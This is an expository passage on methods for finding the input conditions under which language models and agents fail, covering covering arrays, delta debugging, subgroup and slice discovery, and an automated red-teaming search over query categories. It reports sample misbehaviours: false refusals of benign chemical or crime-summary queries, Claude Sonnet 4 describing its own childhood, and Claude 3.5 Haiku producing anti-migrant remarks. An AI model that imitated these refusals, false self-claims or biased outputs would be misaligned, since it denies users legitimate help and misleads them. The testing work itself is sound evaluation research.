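A 1 means that the query has the descriptor. Below the first row, every column has exactly two 1s, and no two columns have them in the same two places. For any two columns, row 1 has "yes, yes". Because their lower 1s are not in the same two places, some row has "yes, no" and another has "no, yes". Together, these 1s take up at most four of the five lower rows, so at least one row has "no, no".

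Six is also the minimum. *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (Choi, Kim and Oh, 2011) restates an older theorem that m tests can cover all pairs for at most C(m−1, ⌊m/2⌋−1) yes-or-no factors, where ⌊m/2⌋ is half of m, rounded down. Five tests can therefore handle only four factors, while six can handle up to ten. Mathematicians have completely solved only this case, pairs of yes-or-no factors.

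Let A be "in Portuguese", B "asks for a table" and C "quotes a long document", as in the earlier example where the model failed on Portuguese tables and on long documents in other languages. Averages hid the effect of language there, but the array doesn't depend on them. The model fails on tests 1 and 2, which combine Portuguese with a table, and on test 5, which combines another language with a long document.

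Six rows could still miss a failure that needs three descriptors, because three yes-or-no factors have eight combinations. Kuhn and colleagues give an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of values for any three of ten such factors.

### How many factors real faults involve

Whether testing pairs is enough depends on how many factors a failure usually requires. Richard Kuhn and others at NIST collected figures on this from bug reports, product recalls and similar records. The table, from Kuhn and colleagues' guide, shows the percentage of failures that needed no more than a given number of factors.

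| System | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

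Pairwise testing would have caught 97% of the medical device failures but only 53% of those in the collision avoidance software. But Kuhn notes in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* that researchers had planted the collision avoidance bugs. SBA Research (2019) lists ten datasets in which no failure involved more than six factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests of all 4-way to 6-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", though it acknowledges that they may miss some defects.

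The counts are less reliable than they look. The browser and server figures come from 194 Mozilla and 171 Apache bug reports. *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002), which analyzed those reports, warns that people may have found the easy bugs first, which would make failures look simpler than they are. But Apache users often listed all their configuration settings, including some that probably made no difference, which would make failures look more complex. The medical figures come from the 109 recalls, out of 342, that gave enough detail to count the conditions. A failure that needs eight conditions is hard to reproduce and harder to write up, so it is less likely to appear in such data.

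Kuhn and colleagues suggest that few faults depend on many conditions at once because programs seldom check many variables together. Of 7,685 branching statements in aircraft software, 74% tested a single variable and 98% tested three or fewer, although one tested 19.

### Whether learned models follow the same pattern

That reason doesn't apply to neural networks, which have no branching statements that check named variables. Haiku's false "No" depended on at least three details: the opening "Is", the lack of brackets and the plain 5. A pairwise array might include "Is" without brackets only in a query that has 5.0 instead of 5, where the failure would probably not appear.

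Some researchers first applied combinatorial coverage to the inside of a network by measuring how many combinations of neuron activity a test set produced. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) objected that most of the possible combinations correspond to adversarial inputs, constructed to fool a model, and very few to natural ones. Its initial experiments also found no correlation between coverage and the number of natural inputs a network got wrong.

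Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, answered this criticism by comparing two datasets with each other instead of with every conceivable combination. Their measure, set-difference coverage, is

|Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

where Tᵗ and Sᵗ are the t-way combinations that occur in datasets T and S. If T contains 200 pairs of values and 20 of them are absent from S, the result is 10%. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones, describing each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region on a map that another network had learned from the images.

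Images with an unfamiliar pair of values were much harder to classify. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network classified 49% of images correctly when all their pairs had occurred in training, but only 18% when at least one had not. Across whole datasets, the link between coverage and error was less consistent. As the rotation increased from 0 to 90 degrees and accuracy fell from 99% to 17%, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images rose steadily to 28%. The share of pairs in the rotated images that were new to the network stayed between 5% and 10% with no clear trend, although it seems like the more relevant measure. The correlation with error also disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out the map region, because two of the other factors hardly change when an image rotates. These results rebut the claim that coverage can't track errors on natural inputs, but only when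 the tester has picked informative factors.

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, tested the measure on six datasets and found that its ability to anticipate errors varied a good deal between them. They then transformed the data so that items from different classes lay further apart. This helped in 10 of 18 comparisons and hurt in three, all on a dataset about rice.

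None of this shows whether testing pairs is enough. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, came closer by asking whether results for one or two changes to an input can predict the results for three or four. They used five trained classifiers, four for images and one that judges whether two questions mean the same. They made images brighter or blurrier, for example, and introduced typos and synonyms into questions. Each kind of change had six levels of severity, from 0 (no change) to 5. Combining three kinds gives 216 settings, of which 1 has no change, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three.

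If the changes acted independently, the accuracies would multiply, so accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% under the separate changes would give 50.4% under all three. Changes often interact, so Arif and colleagues trained a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, on results from tests with at most two changes. More than 90% of its estimates across the 216 settings were within ten percentage points of the true accuracy, although that includes the settings it was trained on. For the settings where all three changes were at level 3 or above, none of which were in its training data, its estimate of the average accuracy was off by at most 10.9 points. The method needed 60–80% fewer model runs than testing every setting.

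For these classifiers, results on pairs were mostly enough to predict results on triples. But an error of ten points would be too large to detect the refusals in the earlier example, where the overall rate was 1%. Blur and darkness both degrade an image gradually, so their joint effect may also be easier to predict than that of a language and a topic. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates can be wrong when three changes interact in a way that no pair reveals, and they found that adding a modest number of three-change tests improved the estimates. It makes sense to do the same with a chat model, testing all pairs and then using part of the budget for triples.

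### Narrowing a failing test

Suppose D in the array stands for "mentions a household chemical" and E for "asks for step-by-step instructions", and the model refuses whenever both hold. Only test 1 combines them, so it fails and the other five pass. The tester now has one failing query with ten descriptors, which form 45 pairs.

The quickest way to narrow down the candidate combinations is to eliminate any that also occur in a passing test. If the model always behaves the same way, such a combination can't be sufficient for the failure. This rules out all ten single descriptors and 30 of the 45 pairs, leaving 15 pairs. In larger problems, many candidates remain. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a failing test with 20 factors, which contains 4,845 four-way combinations.

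The tester now needs new queries. Delta debugging removes parts of a failing input and keeps each removal that doesn't stop the failure. Here, the tester first removes descriptors F to J, leaving A to E, and the model still refuses. The model answers a query with only A and B but refuses one with C, D and E. It then answers a query with C alone and refuses one with D and E. It answers when D or E appears alone, so after seven queries the tester has a minimal conjunction, "D AND E".

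The tester was lucky that D and E were in the same half. If they had been in different halves, the model would have answered both, and the tester would have had to cut the list into smaller pieces and remove one piece at a time. With ten descriptors, removing each one individually would take only ten queries. The method saves many more queries on long inputs, such as a prompt of 200 sentences in which only two matter.

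All of these procedures go wrong when causes overlap. Suppose F means "quotes a crime report", I means "asks for a summary", and the model also refuses whenever both hold. F and I, like D and E, occur together only in test 1, so the pattern of passes and failures doesn't change. If the tester removes one descriptor at a time from the full query, putting each back before trying the next, the model refuses every time, and none of the ten seems to matter. Delta debugging avoids that mistake but still finds only "D AND E", because it discards F to J at the first step. The tester can check for a second cause by removing the chemical from the original query and running it again. If the model still refuses, there is another condition to find.

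A failure can also mask others. The 15 suspect pairs are the ones whose two descriptors appear together only in test 1. If the model refuses that query, it never writes the table or the summary, so nobody can tell whether it would have made a mistake in them. The array includes those pairs, but the refusal leaves them untested for other kinds of failure.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate masking with a short program that has five inputs, a to e. One line is wrong. The program reaches it when c and d are true, unless a and b are also both true, because then an earlier line returns an answer first. Comparing passing and failing tests gives two minimal conditions for failure, "NOT a AND c AND d" and "NOT b AND c AND d", and both are correct even though the program has only one mistake.

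### When failures happen by chance

These methods of narrowing assume that the same input always produces the same result, as Kuhn and colleagues state explicitly. Cody and colleagues warn that for machine learning, testing each combination once may be inadequate. If a combination causes a failure with probability p on each independent run, all n runs pass with probability (1−p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs

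n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1−p)

At a failure rate of 10%, this comes to 29 runs, and at 2% it comes to 149. (Three divided by the rate is a good approximation.) The array of six queries therefore needs 174 runs at the 10% rate and 894 at the 2% rate. Even then, the 95% applies to each combination separately, so a tester looking for several such failures will probably miss some.

Murray and colleagues ran each rewording twenty times. That gives an 88% chance of catching a failure that happens 10% of the time, but only a 33% chance of catching one that happens 2% of the time. Haiku answered "2+5=7?" correctly in all twenty runs, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%.

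To find out whether a combination of conditions is dangerous, it is better to test many different wordings of a query than to repeat one. Each row of the array only describes a query, and countless wordings can fit that description. Suppose a combination fails 10% of the time because one wording in ten always fails and the others never do. Running a single randomly chosen wording 29 times gives a 10% chance of finding the failure, while running 29 different wordings once each gives a 95% chance. Repeating one wording is useful for measuring how much the model's behavior varies on that wording.

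Chance affects the narrowing step most, because a query containing the combination that causes the failure may pass by luck, and elimination can then wrongly rule that combination out. In the delta debugging example, three of the reduced queries contained both D and E. If the model refuses such queries only 10% of the time, and the tester runs each one 29 times, there is still a 13% chance that at least one of the three will pass every run and send the search in the wrong direction.

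Running each query more times also increases the chance of a false alarm. If the model refuses 1% of queries for unrelated reasons, 29 runs of a harmless query have a 25% chance of producing at least one refusal. Requiring two refusals before counting a query as failing cuts the false alarm rate to about 3%, but it also lowers the chance of catching a real failure that occurs in 10% of runs from 95% to 80%. Getting back to 95% takes 46 runs per query, which raises the false alarm rate to about 8%.

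## Finding conditions in failures already recorded

A developer who has a log of marked replies can look for conditions in it before running any new tests. If the log records attributes of each input, such as its language and topic, a program can search for combinations with unusually many failures. If the log contains only raw text or images, a program can group similar items, and a person or a language model can then try to describe what each group has in common.

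The log needs to include passes as well as failures. Failures alone give P(C | o), the share of failures that meet a condition, but not P(o | C), the rate at which inputs meeting it fail. If 90% of a model's false refusals are in English, but so are 90% of all its queries, then the model falsely refuses English queries no more often than others.

### Searching through known attributes

Data miners call the search over attributes subgroup discovery. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) defines it as finding subgroups that stand out with respect to a target variable, which here is whether the model failed. Most scores for "standing out" combine the size of a subgroup with how far it differs from the whole dataset. A common one is weighted relative accuracy, whose formula appears in *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery* (2011). In the notation for risk modes it is

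P(C) × (P(o | C) − P(o))

Multiplying this by the number of inputs gives the number of failures under C beyond those expected from the overall failure rate. The table applies the measure to the earlier log of 10,000 queries and 100 refusals.

| Condition | Queries | Refusals | Expected at 1% | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, step-by-step | 200 | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Crime report, summary | 400 | 40 | 4 | 36 |
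| Step-by-step alone | 1,600 | 48 | 16 | 32 |
| Chemical alone | 1,500 | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| One refused query | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A condition that matches one refused query scores less than 1. But "chemical alone" scores almost as well as the full conjunction, although the model refuses only 3% of the queries it matches, compared with 20% for the conjunction. Analysts can shift the balance by raising the size term to a power α, which *Discovering outstanding subgroup lists for numeric targets using MDL* (2020) describes as controlling the trade-off between coverage and difference. With α at 0.5, the conjunction scores about 3.5 times as high as "chemical alone". With α at 0, only the failure rate counts, so the condition that matches one refused query scores highest. The right setting depends on whether the developer mainly wants to reduce total refusals or to find the users most likely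 to be refused.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes SliceLine, which searches combinations of attributes level by level. It starts with slices defined by a single attribute, checks that each one reaches a minimum size, and scores it by its size and errors. It then moves on to pairs of attributes, and so on. Pruning rules avoid most of the computation. Adding an attribute can never make a slice larger, so if only 12 queries are both in Portuguese and about chemicals, and the minimum is 50, the program can skip every longer combination that contains both. The number of failures can't grow either, so a slice with 20 failures can't contain a narrower one with an excess above 20. *HiBug2* (2025) also prunes by size and limits how many attributes a slice can combine.

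The failure rate, however, can rise or fall when a descriptor is added. In the earlier example of the Portuguese tables, a program that discarded descriptors with average failure rates would wrongly drop language at the first level. A program that stopped extending a condition as soon as it qualified could also miss conjunctions with higher failure rates. With τ at 2%, "chemical alone" would qualify at 3%, and the program would never report the conjunction with a rate of 20%.

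Such a search tends to return repetitive results. After "chemical, step-by-step", the next entries might be the same condition with "in English" or "under fifty words" added. *Discovering outstanding subgroup lists* therefore looks for a set of subgroups that score well individually but overlap as little as possible. *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery* adds two criteria that depend on the reader: whether a subgroup is surprising, and whether anyone can act on it.

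### Correcting for many tests

Twenty yes-or-no descriptors give 1,350 conditions that require one, two or three of them to be "yes". Suppose each condition matches 50 queries and none affects the model's refusal rate, which is 1%. Each condition then has a 1.4% chance of containing three or more refusals, so about 19 of the 1,350 would show a refusal rate of at least 6% by luck.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which describes the program Slice Finder, warns about this problem with small samples. Slice Finder requires a minimum effect size, so the model must do worse inside a slice than outside it by a sufficient margin. It also corrects for the number of tests, and the paper compares three ways to do this.

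The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 0.05 becomes about 0.00004. A condition that matches 50 queries then needs six refusals rather than three to count as significant. This limits the chance of even one false alarm, but it misses many of the weaker real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported conditions. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and reports the first k conditions.

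Slice Finder uses a third method, α-investing, which starts with an allowance for error. Each test uses up some of the allowance and each discovery adds some back, so the method works best when the most promising conditions are tested first. The order of the tests makes no difference to Benjamini-Hochberg. *AutoSlicer* (2022) also looks at promising slices first, using a queue sorted by p-value.

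Overlapping conditions share queries, so their tests are not independent. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding subgroups on which a classifier performs unusually, uses the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which remains valid under any dependence between the tests. Its thresholds are stricter than Benjamini-Hochberg's by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m for m tests, or about 7.8 for 1,350 tests.

*SubROC* also splits the data in two, searches one part and tests only the resulting subgroups on the other. For each subgroup, it draws 1,000 random subsets of the test part with the same size and class balance, and counts how many score as extremely as the subgroup. The smallest p-value this test can produce is about 0.001. That is low enough when the search has produced ten candidates, since the strictest threshold is then 0.0017, but not for testing all 1,350 conditions, where it is about 0.000005.

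Splitting the data also gives a fair estimate of the failure rate, but each part contains fewer failures. With an even split, the chemical condition would have about 20 refusals in each part and pass easily, but a real condition with only four refusals in the whole log would probably be missed.

### Grouping first and describing afterwards

A search over attributes can only find conditions that someone has recorded. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some of these models rely on the presence of a chest drain, a device used to treat the condition, and so miss patients who don't have one yet. The hospital may not have recorded which X-rays show a drain.

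Slice discovery methods get around this by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to an item, so that similar items get similar numbers. Domino uses a network that places images and text in the same space, and then sorts the images into groups. It assumes that each group has a typical position in the space, a typical correct label and a typical prediction by the model under test. It chooses the groups that maximise

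Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

where j is a group, and z, y and ŷ are an image's embedding, correct label and predicted label. With γ at zero, Domino groups images by content alone. A higher γ produces groups in which the model makes the same mistake. Finally, Domino averages the embeddings in a group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the closest phrase from a list of thousands.

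The groups depend partly on the predicted label, so belonging to one can't be an input condition. Only the phrase can be one, and someone still has to check it.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, covering photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had a known slice on which the model did badly, for example because the slice was rare in the training data or had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of these slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. Its top phrase was the name of the slice in 35% of settings. For photographs where a misleading correlation caused the errors, its grouping step did worse than sorting the images by correct and predicted label.

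### What people infer from a slice

These tests measured whether a method recovered slices researchers already knew about. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* whether slices help people reach correct conclusions about a model. They trained an image model to detect everyday objects and ran Domino and another method, PlaneSpot, on photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a baseline, they used random selections of photographs in which the model had missed the object.

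Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices of up to 20 photographs and, for each slice, described a group of photographs on which they thought the model did badly. This gave 180 hypotheses. The researchers then searched for photographs that fitted each description, whether or not the model had got them right, and found at least 15 for 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

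| Source of slice | Correct hypotheses | Photographs fitting the user's description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| All | 51% | |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Users found the slices from both methods easier to describe than random errors, but how easily they could describe a slice did not indicate whether their description was right. The number of photographs that fitted a hypothesis had almost no correlation with its correctness. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Three users described each slice, and all three described the same group for only a quarter of the slices from the two methods.

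Coherent slices probably mislead people because the methods look for high error rates, so they can pick out just the failures in a group. Suppose a model detects 70% of giraffes in general and also 70% of giraffes behind fences. Among 100 photographs of giraffes behind fences, it misses 30. A user who sees a slice made up of 20 of those 30 will conclude that fences are the problem, because the slice leaves out the 70 successful detections that would show fences make no difference.

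The study was small and covered one image model, so its percentages may not carry over to language models. The selection problem still applies to them, since it arises whenever someone infers a failure condition from examples chosen because the model failed on them.

Methods for finding slices have improved since then. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) links each item to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space and looks for a set with both high error and many links inside it. On Domino's benchmark, an average of 47% to 61% of a slice's top ten items belonged to the known failing slice, depending on the type of slice, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. Some slices reflect only noise, so *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks slices to let people look at the most informative ones first. It favours slices whose items are close together and get the same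 wrong label. Neither method solves the giraffe problem, because a slice containing only the failing part of a group can also be compact and consistent.

A more direct remedy is to make hypotheses easier to check. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that lets a developer name an attribute in ordinary words and has a language model label the whole dataset for it, including the cases that passed. The hypothesis then becomes a descriptor with a measurable failure rate. In one example, a developer suspects that a filter for toxic comments wrongly flags text about Muslims. A keyword search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that refer to Saudi Arabia or Turkey, but a language model can catch them.

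Labelling errors matter when a condition is rare. Suppose a language model correctly tags all 200 chemical queries that ask for steps, but wrongly tags 2% of the other 9,800. That adds 196 queries, so nearly half of the tags are wrong, and the measured refusal rate for the tagged queries drops from 20% to about 10%.

### Grouping failures by what went wrong

Grouping failures by topic can combine different mistakes and separate instances of the same one, so several newer methods ask a language model to explain each failure and then group the explanations. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) does this with videos of robots and car crashes. The groups depend on the quality of the explanations. For kitchen robots, the best model's explanation agreed with the expert's in 76% of simulated failures but only 57% of real ones, according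 to a judge model.

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. It collects failures by generating new questions with checkable answers, but its grouping step would work on any log that includes passes. For each failure, a language model compares the wrong answer with the right one and describes the error. ProbeLLM joins this description to the question and embeds the result. A clustering program then groups failures in dense regions and leaves isolated ones ungrouped as noise. For five of the models tested, this noise made up between 32% and 51% of the failures.

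To describe a group of failures, ProbeLLM selects a few from its centre and several from its edge. It pairs each edge failure with the most similar question the model answered correctly. Suppose a model miscounts the days between two dates. The central failures alone might suggest "errors in date arithmetic". If the nearest correct answers all concern periods without a 29 February, the description can narrow to periods that include a leap day. By bringing correct answers back into the analysis, these pairs suggest where the failures stop, which an input condition has to specify. But a few pairs aren't enough to confirm that boundary or to give a failure rate on either side of it.

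*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that manages the model's context and determines when the agent stops. If an agent analyses a table without saving the result as a CSV file, and queries a database without saving the result as a JSON file, ProbeAgent should treat these as the same error. If the agent tries to save a file and fails, the file is also missing, but the remedy is different.

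A language model therefore explains each failure in a fixed form: what the agent did or omitted, at what stage, under what condition of the task (the "trigger"), and what it should have done. ProbeAgent embeds this explanation together with a short summary, then subtracts the average of all the embeddings because all descriptions of agent failures sound somewhat alike. It automatically links very similar pairs and leaves very dissimilar ones unlinked. For close neighbours in between, a judge model decides whether the two failures have the same mechanism.

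Linking similar failures can put dissimilar ones in the same group, because failure A may resemble B and B may resemble C although A and C have little in common. ProbeAgent therefore splits a group unless the average similarity between its members exceeds the highest similarity between a member and any failure outside the group by a set margin. In a test on 961 failures, removing this rule reduced the number of groups from 505 to 23, one of which contained 650 failures.

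ProbeAgent also sets a boundary for each group of failures, but it does so by comparing them with other failures instead of passes. It takes the 15 most similar failures outside the group and requires a description that applies to every member and to none of these 15. Otherwise, the group remains unresolved. This check separates one kind of error from another, but not the tasks the agent fails from those it passes.

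One description covers four failures in which the agent had to deliver a JSON file but kept researching until the run ended and never created it. Requiring a JSON file is a property of the task, so it could be part of a condition C. To establish a risk mode, someone would still need to know how often the agents delivered JSON files successfully. Another description covers agents that keep planning a required call without making it. That is mostly a failure signature, and it gives a developer little idea of which tasks to worry about.

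Huang and colleagues ran ProbeAgent on 22 configurations of models and harnesses, two of which produced no recorded failures. The other 20 produced 1,244 failures, which fell into 565 groups. (The 961 failures are a smaller set that they used for comparisons. In that set, 264 failures that a conventional list of categories would label "incomplete" were spread across 163 groups.)

| Failures in the group | Groups | Share of groups |
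|---|---|---|
| One failure | 361 | 64% |
| Several, all from one configuration | 177 | 31% |
| Several, from two or more configurations | 27 | 5% |

Most of the groups are single incidents, and few extend beyond one configuration. Sharing was more common between related configurations, which differed only in the model version or the harness. Four of the nine related pairs had at least one group in common, compared with 26 of the other 181 pairs. However, two of those four pairs were the same model in different harnesses, and one of the two no longer had a group in common when the researchers counted only runs that finished in time. ProbeAgent also generated new tasks for each configuration as it ran, so two agents with the same weakness may never have faced similar tasks. The low overall figure for sharing therefore doesn't show that agents have few weaknesses in common.

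To test the descriptions, Huang and colleagues first set aside every fourth failure. A language model later read the finished descriptions and assigned each withheld failure to a group or to none. The judge then compared each assigned failure with one of the group's original members and agreed that the mechanism was the same in 88.5% of cases. This figure counts only the failures that were assigned to a group, so it could be high even if most withheld failures matched nothing. That is a real possibility because so many groups contain a single failure. Another limitation is that the same language model assigned the failures and judged the matches.

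A human check partly makes up for this. Two annotators reviewed 30 withheld failures that had been assigned to a group. They accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of similar descriptions taken from other groups. The descriptions therefore seem to work reasonably well for recognising an error after it has occurred. Testing whether they predict errors would require applying the trigger to new tasks and counting the successes as well as the failures. ProbeAgent begins to do this by building further tasks with the same trigger.

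### Grouping tasks by which models fail

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks by which models fail on them. It treats two tasks as related if the same models fail on both, even if one is about biology and the other about programming.

Saban took 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, with results from 18 models, and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed. Each task has a row of 18 entries showing whether each model passed. More than half of the entries were missing, so Saban filled them with each model's average. FailureScope combines this row, weighted 0.9, with an embedding of the task's text, weighted 0.1. This produced 25 clusters, most of which contain tasks from more than one benchmark.

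A silhouette score measures how well separated clusters are. For each task, it compares the average distance a to the other tasks in its cluster with the average distance b to those in the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means tasks lie about as close to a neighbouring cluster as to their own. FailureScope's average is 0.119, so the clusters overlap a lot. The score also depends heavily on how the gaps in the data are filled. When Saban filled them with zeros instead of averages, the score rose to 0.774 and there were only 10 clusters.

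Saban defends the low score with a permutation test on a rerun that gave 23 clusters and a silhouette score of 0.140. The test keeps every task in its cluster but shuffles each model's results among the tasks. This preserves each model's failure rate but removes any tendency of models to fail on the same tasks. In 1,000 shuffles, the average score was −0.085, and none reached 0.140.

The test shows that the models' failures coincide more often than chance would produce, which is expected because some tasks are harder than others. The test gives much weaker support to the specific clusters. Saban had fitted them to the real results, so they were bound to fit shuffled results worse. A stricter test would rerun the clustering on each shuffled table and compare the best scores, but Saban did not do this because it would have taken too much computation.

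Even a well-separated cluster of this kind wouldn't be an input condition. The row of passes and failures describes how models responded to a task, not what the task contains, so nobody can fill it in for a new query without running the models. A language model labelled each cluster based on five typical tasks. But when a second model checked the labels in an earlier version with 15 clusters, only 55% of sampled tasks fitted their cluster's label, compared with 93% for clusters of arithmetic problems.

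The pattern can also reflect how the models were tested. In the cluster labelled business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the tasks, while Llama-3 70B, a much older and weaker model, failed 7%. Saban scored GPT-5.4's answers with the project's own checkers but took Llama's results from an archived public leaderboard. A difference in scoring seems a more likely explanation than a gap in GPT-5.4's knowledge of business.

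FailureScope is more convincing as a way to choose tests. Saban left out each model in turn, built the clusters from the other 17, and used those clusters to pick 50 tasks for the model left out. The ranking of the model's weak areas from those tasks had a correlation of 0.81 with its full results, compared with 0.34 for 50 random tasks. With 500 tasks the advantage largely disappeared, and some other methods did better.

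The clusters can also suggest where to look for a condition. Saban applied the method to 363 conversations of varying length with five models, this time without using the text. The largest cluster contained 162 conversations on which every model failed. Most of them were at the greatest of seven depths, although the program was not given the depths. Depth is a property of the input, so a tester can measure the failure rate at each level. But depth alone doesn't explain the whole cluster. Only 96 of the 363 conversations were at the greatest depth, so at least 66 of the 162 were at lesser depths.

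## Generating inputs to search for failing conditions

A condition that matches one query in 100,000 will probably not appear in a log of 10,000 queries. But if a model fails on 30% of such queries, a service that handles 100 million queries will produce about 300 of these failures. A tester can write rare queries on purpose, but can't write all of them. *STELLAR* (2026), a program for testing applications built on language models, gives the example of eight features with at least five values each, which have more than 390,000 combinations.

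The methods in this section search the combinations instead of listing them. They start from descriptions of inputs, have a language model write queries that match them, send the queries to the model under test, and score the replies. The scores determine which descriptions to try next.

### Searching over categories

Red-teaming means testing a system by looking for inputs that make it misbehave. Some automated methods adjust a prompt word by word until the model fails, but they tend to find strings that no ordinary user would type. In abstractive red-teaming, Rahn and colleagues search over categories of queries, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Each category combines attributes described in natural language, and many different queries can fit it.

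The method needs a category generator, which proposes categories, and a query generator, which writes queries that fit a given category. To train them, Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million user queries from public datasets and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list ten attributes of each. They paired every query with four categories, defined by one, two, three and four of its attributes respectively. The category generator is a copy of a small open model trained to produce categories like these, and the query generator is another copy trained to write matching queries.

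A third model gives each query and reply a violation score for one principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." GPT-4.1-Mini compared pairs of examples and picked the worse one, and the scoring model learned scores r that reproduce these choices:

P(A is worse than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of two points means A is worse with a probability of about 88%. Only gaps are meaningful, so a score of 5 for sexism can't be compared with a score of 5 for illegal activity. A category's score is the average over 16 queries.

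Many violations occur simply because the user asks for them. A filter model therefore scores how innocent each query x looks, and the search uses

score = r(x, y) if f(x) ≥ κ, and otherwise a fixed minimum

where y is the reply, f(x) is the filter's score and κ is a cut-off. With a high κ, a category can score well only if the model misbehaves in response to innocent queries.

Rahn and colleagues give two algorithms for finding high-scoring categories. Category-Level RL uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more likely. The category generator writes two categories, the program tests both, and training makes the higher-scoring one more likely and the other less likely. The query generator stays fixed, so training can't make it produce strange wordings that happen to work. During training, a category's reward is its highest query score, because this produced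 categories with better average scores than rewarding the average did.

Query-Category Iteration searches without training a model. It keeps a pool of the five highest-scoring queries found so far and has Claude 3.7 Sonnet write five attributes that describe them. It then generates 240 new queries, with 40 based on random categories and 40 based on random subsets of the attributes for each subset size from one to five. The five highest-scoring queries, old or new, form the next pool. Fifteen of these searches run in parallel because each one soon settles on a single kind of query.

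### What the category search found

Rahn and colleagues applied the method to seven models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4.1-Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. They used 12 principles from an early version of Claude's constitution, covering discrimination, illegal and unethical behaviour, cruelty, abuse, conspiracy theories, power-seeking, and claims to have a body or a life history.

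As a baseline, they drew categories at random from the category generator, an approach they compare to simulating a deployment. Each method could send 102,400 queries to the model, enough to test 6,400 categories. The table gives the average score of the best category for Llama on five of the principles.

| Principle | Random sampling | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
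| AI supremacy | 2.9 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Personal history | 2.3 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Sexism | −0.9 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| Religious discrimination | −0.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Unethical behaviour | −1.3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

Both algorithms beat random sampling on all 12 principles for Llama and on the smaller set of principles tested with Gemma, Qwen and GPT-4.1-Mini. For Llama, Category-Level RL reached a higher final score on 11 of the 12 principles, but Query-Category Iteration improved faster and did better with few queries.

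These comparisons did not use the filter, so they include violations that the user requested. For the principle against abusing the user, the best category that Category-Level RL found for GPT-4.1-Mini had more than ten attributes, including several instructions for the assistant to be rude. The table shows that the algorithms are good at raising the score, but it doesn't show how quickly they find failures on innocent queries.

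Searches with the filter produced the more surprising examples. When users asked Claude Sonnet 4 in Chinese for a short, chatty essay about the Spring Festival, it often wrote about its own childhood and its mother's cleaning. One could object that the model was following the genre, since chatty holiday essays are normally written in the first person. Claude 3.5 Haiku often mentioned "aggressive migrants" when asked in Russian for a set number of disadvantages of Paris, based on tourists' experiences.

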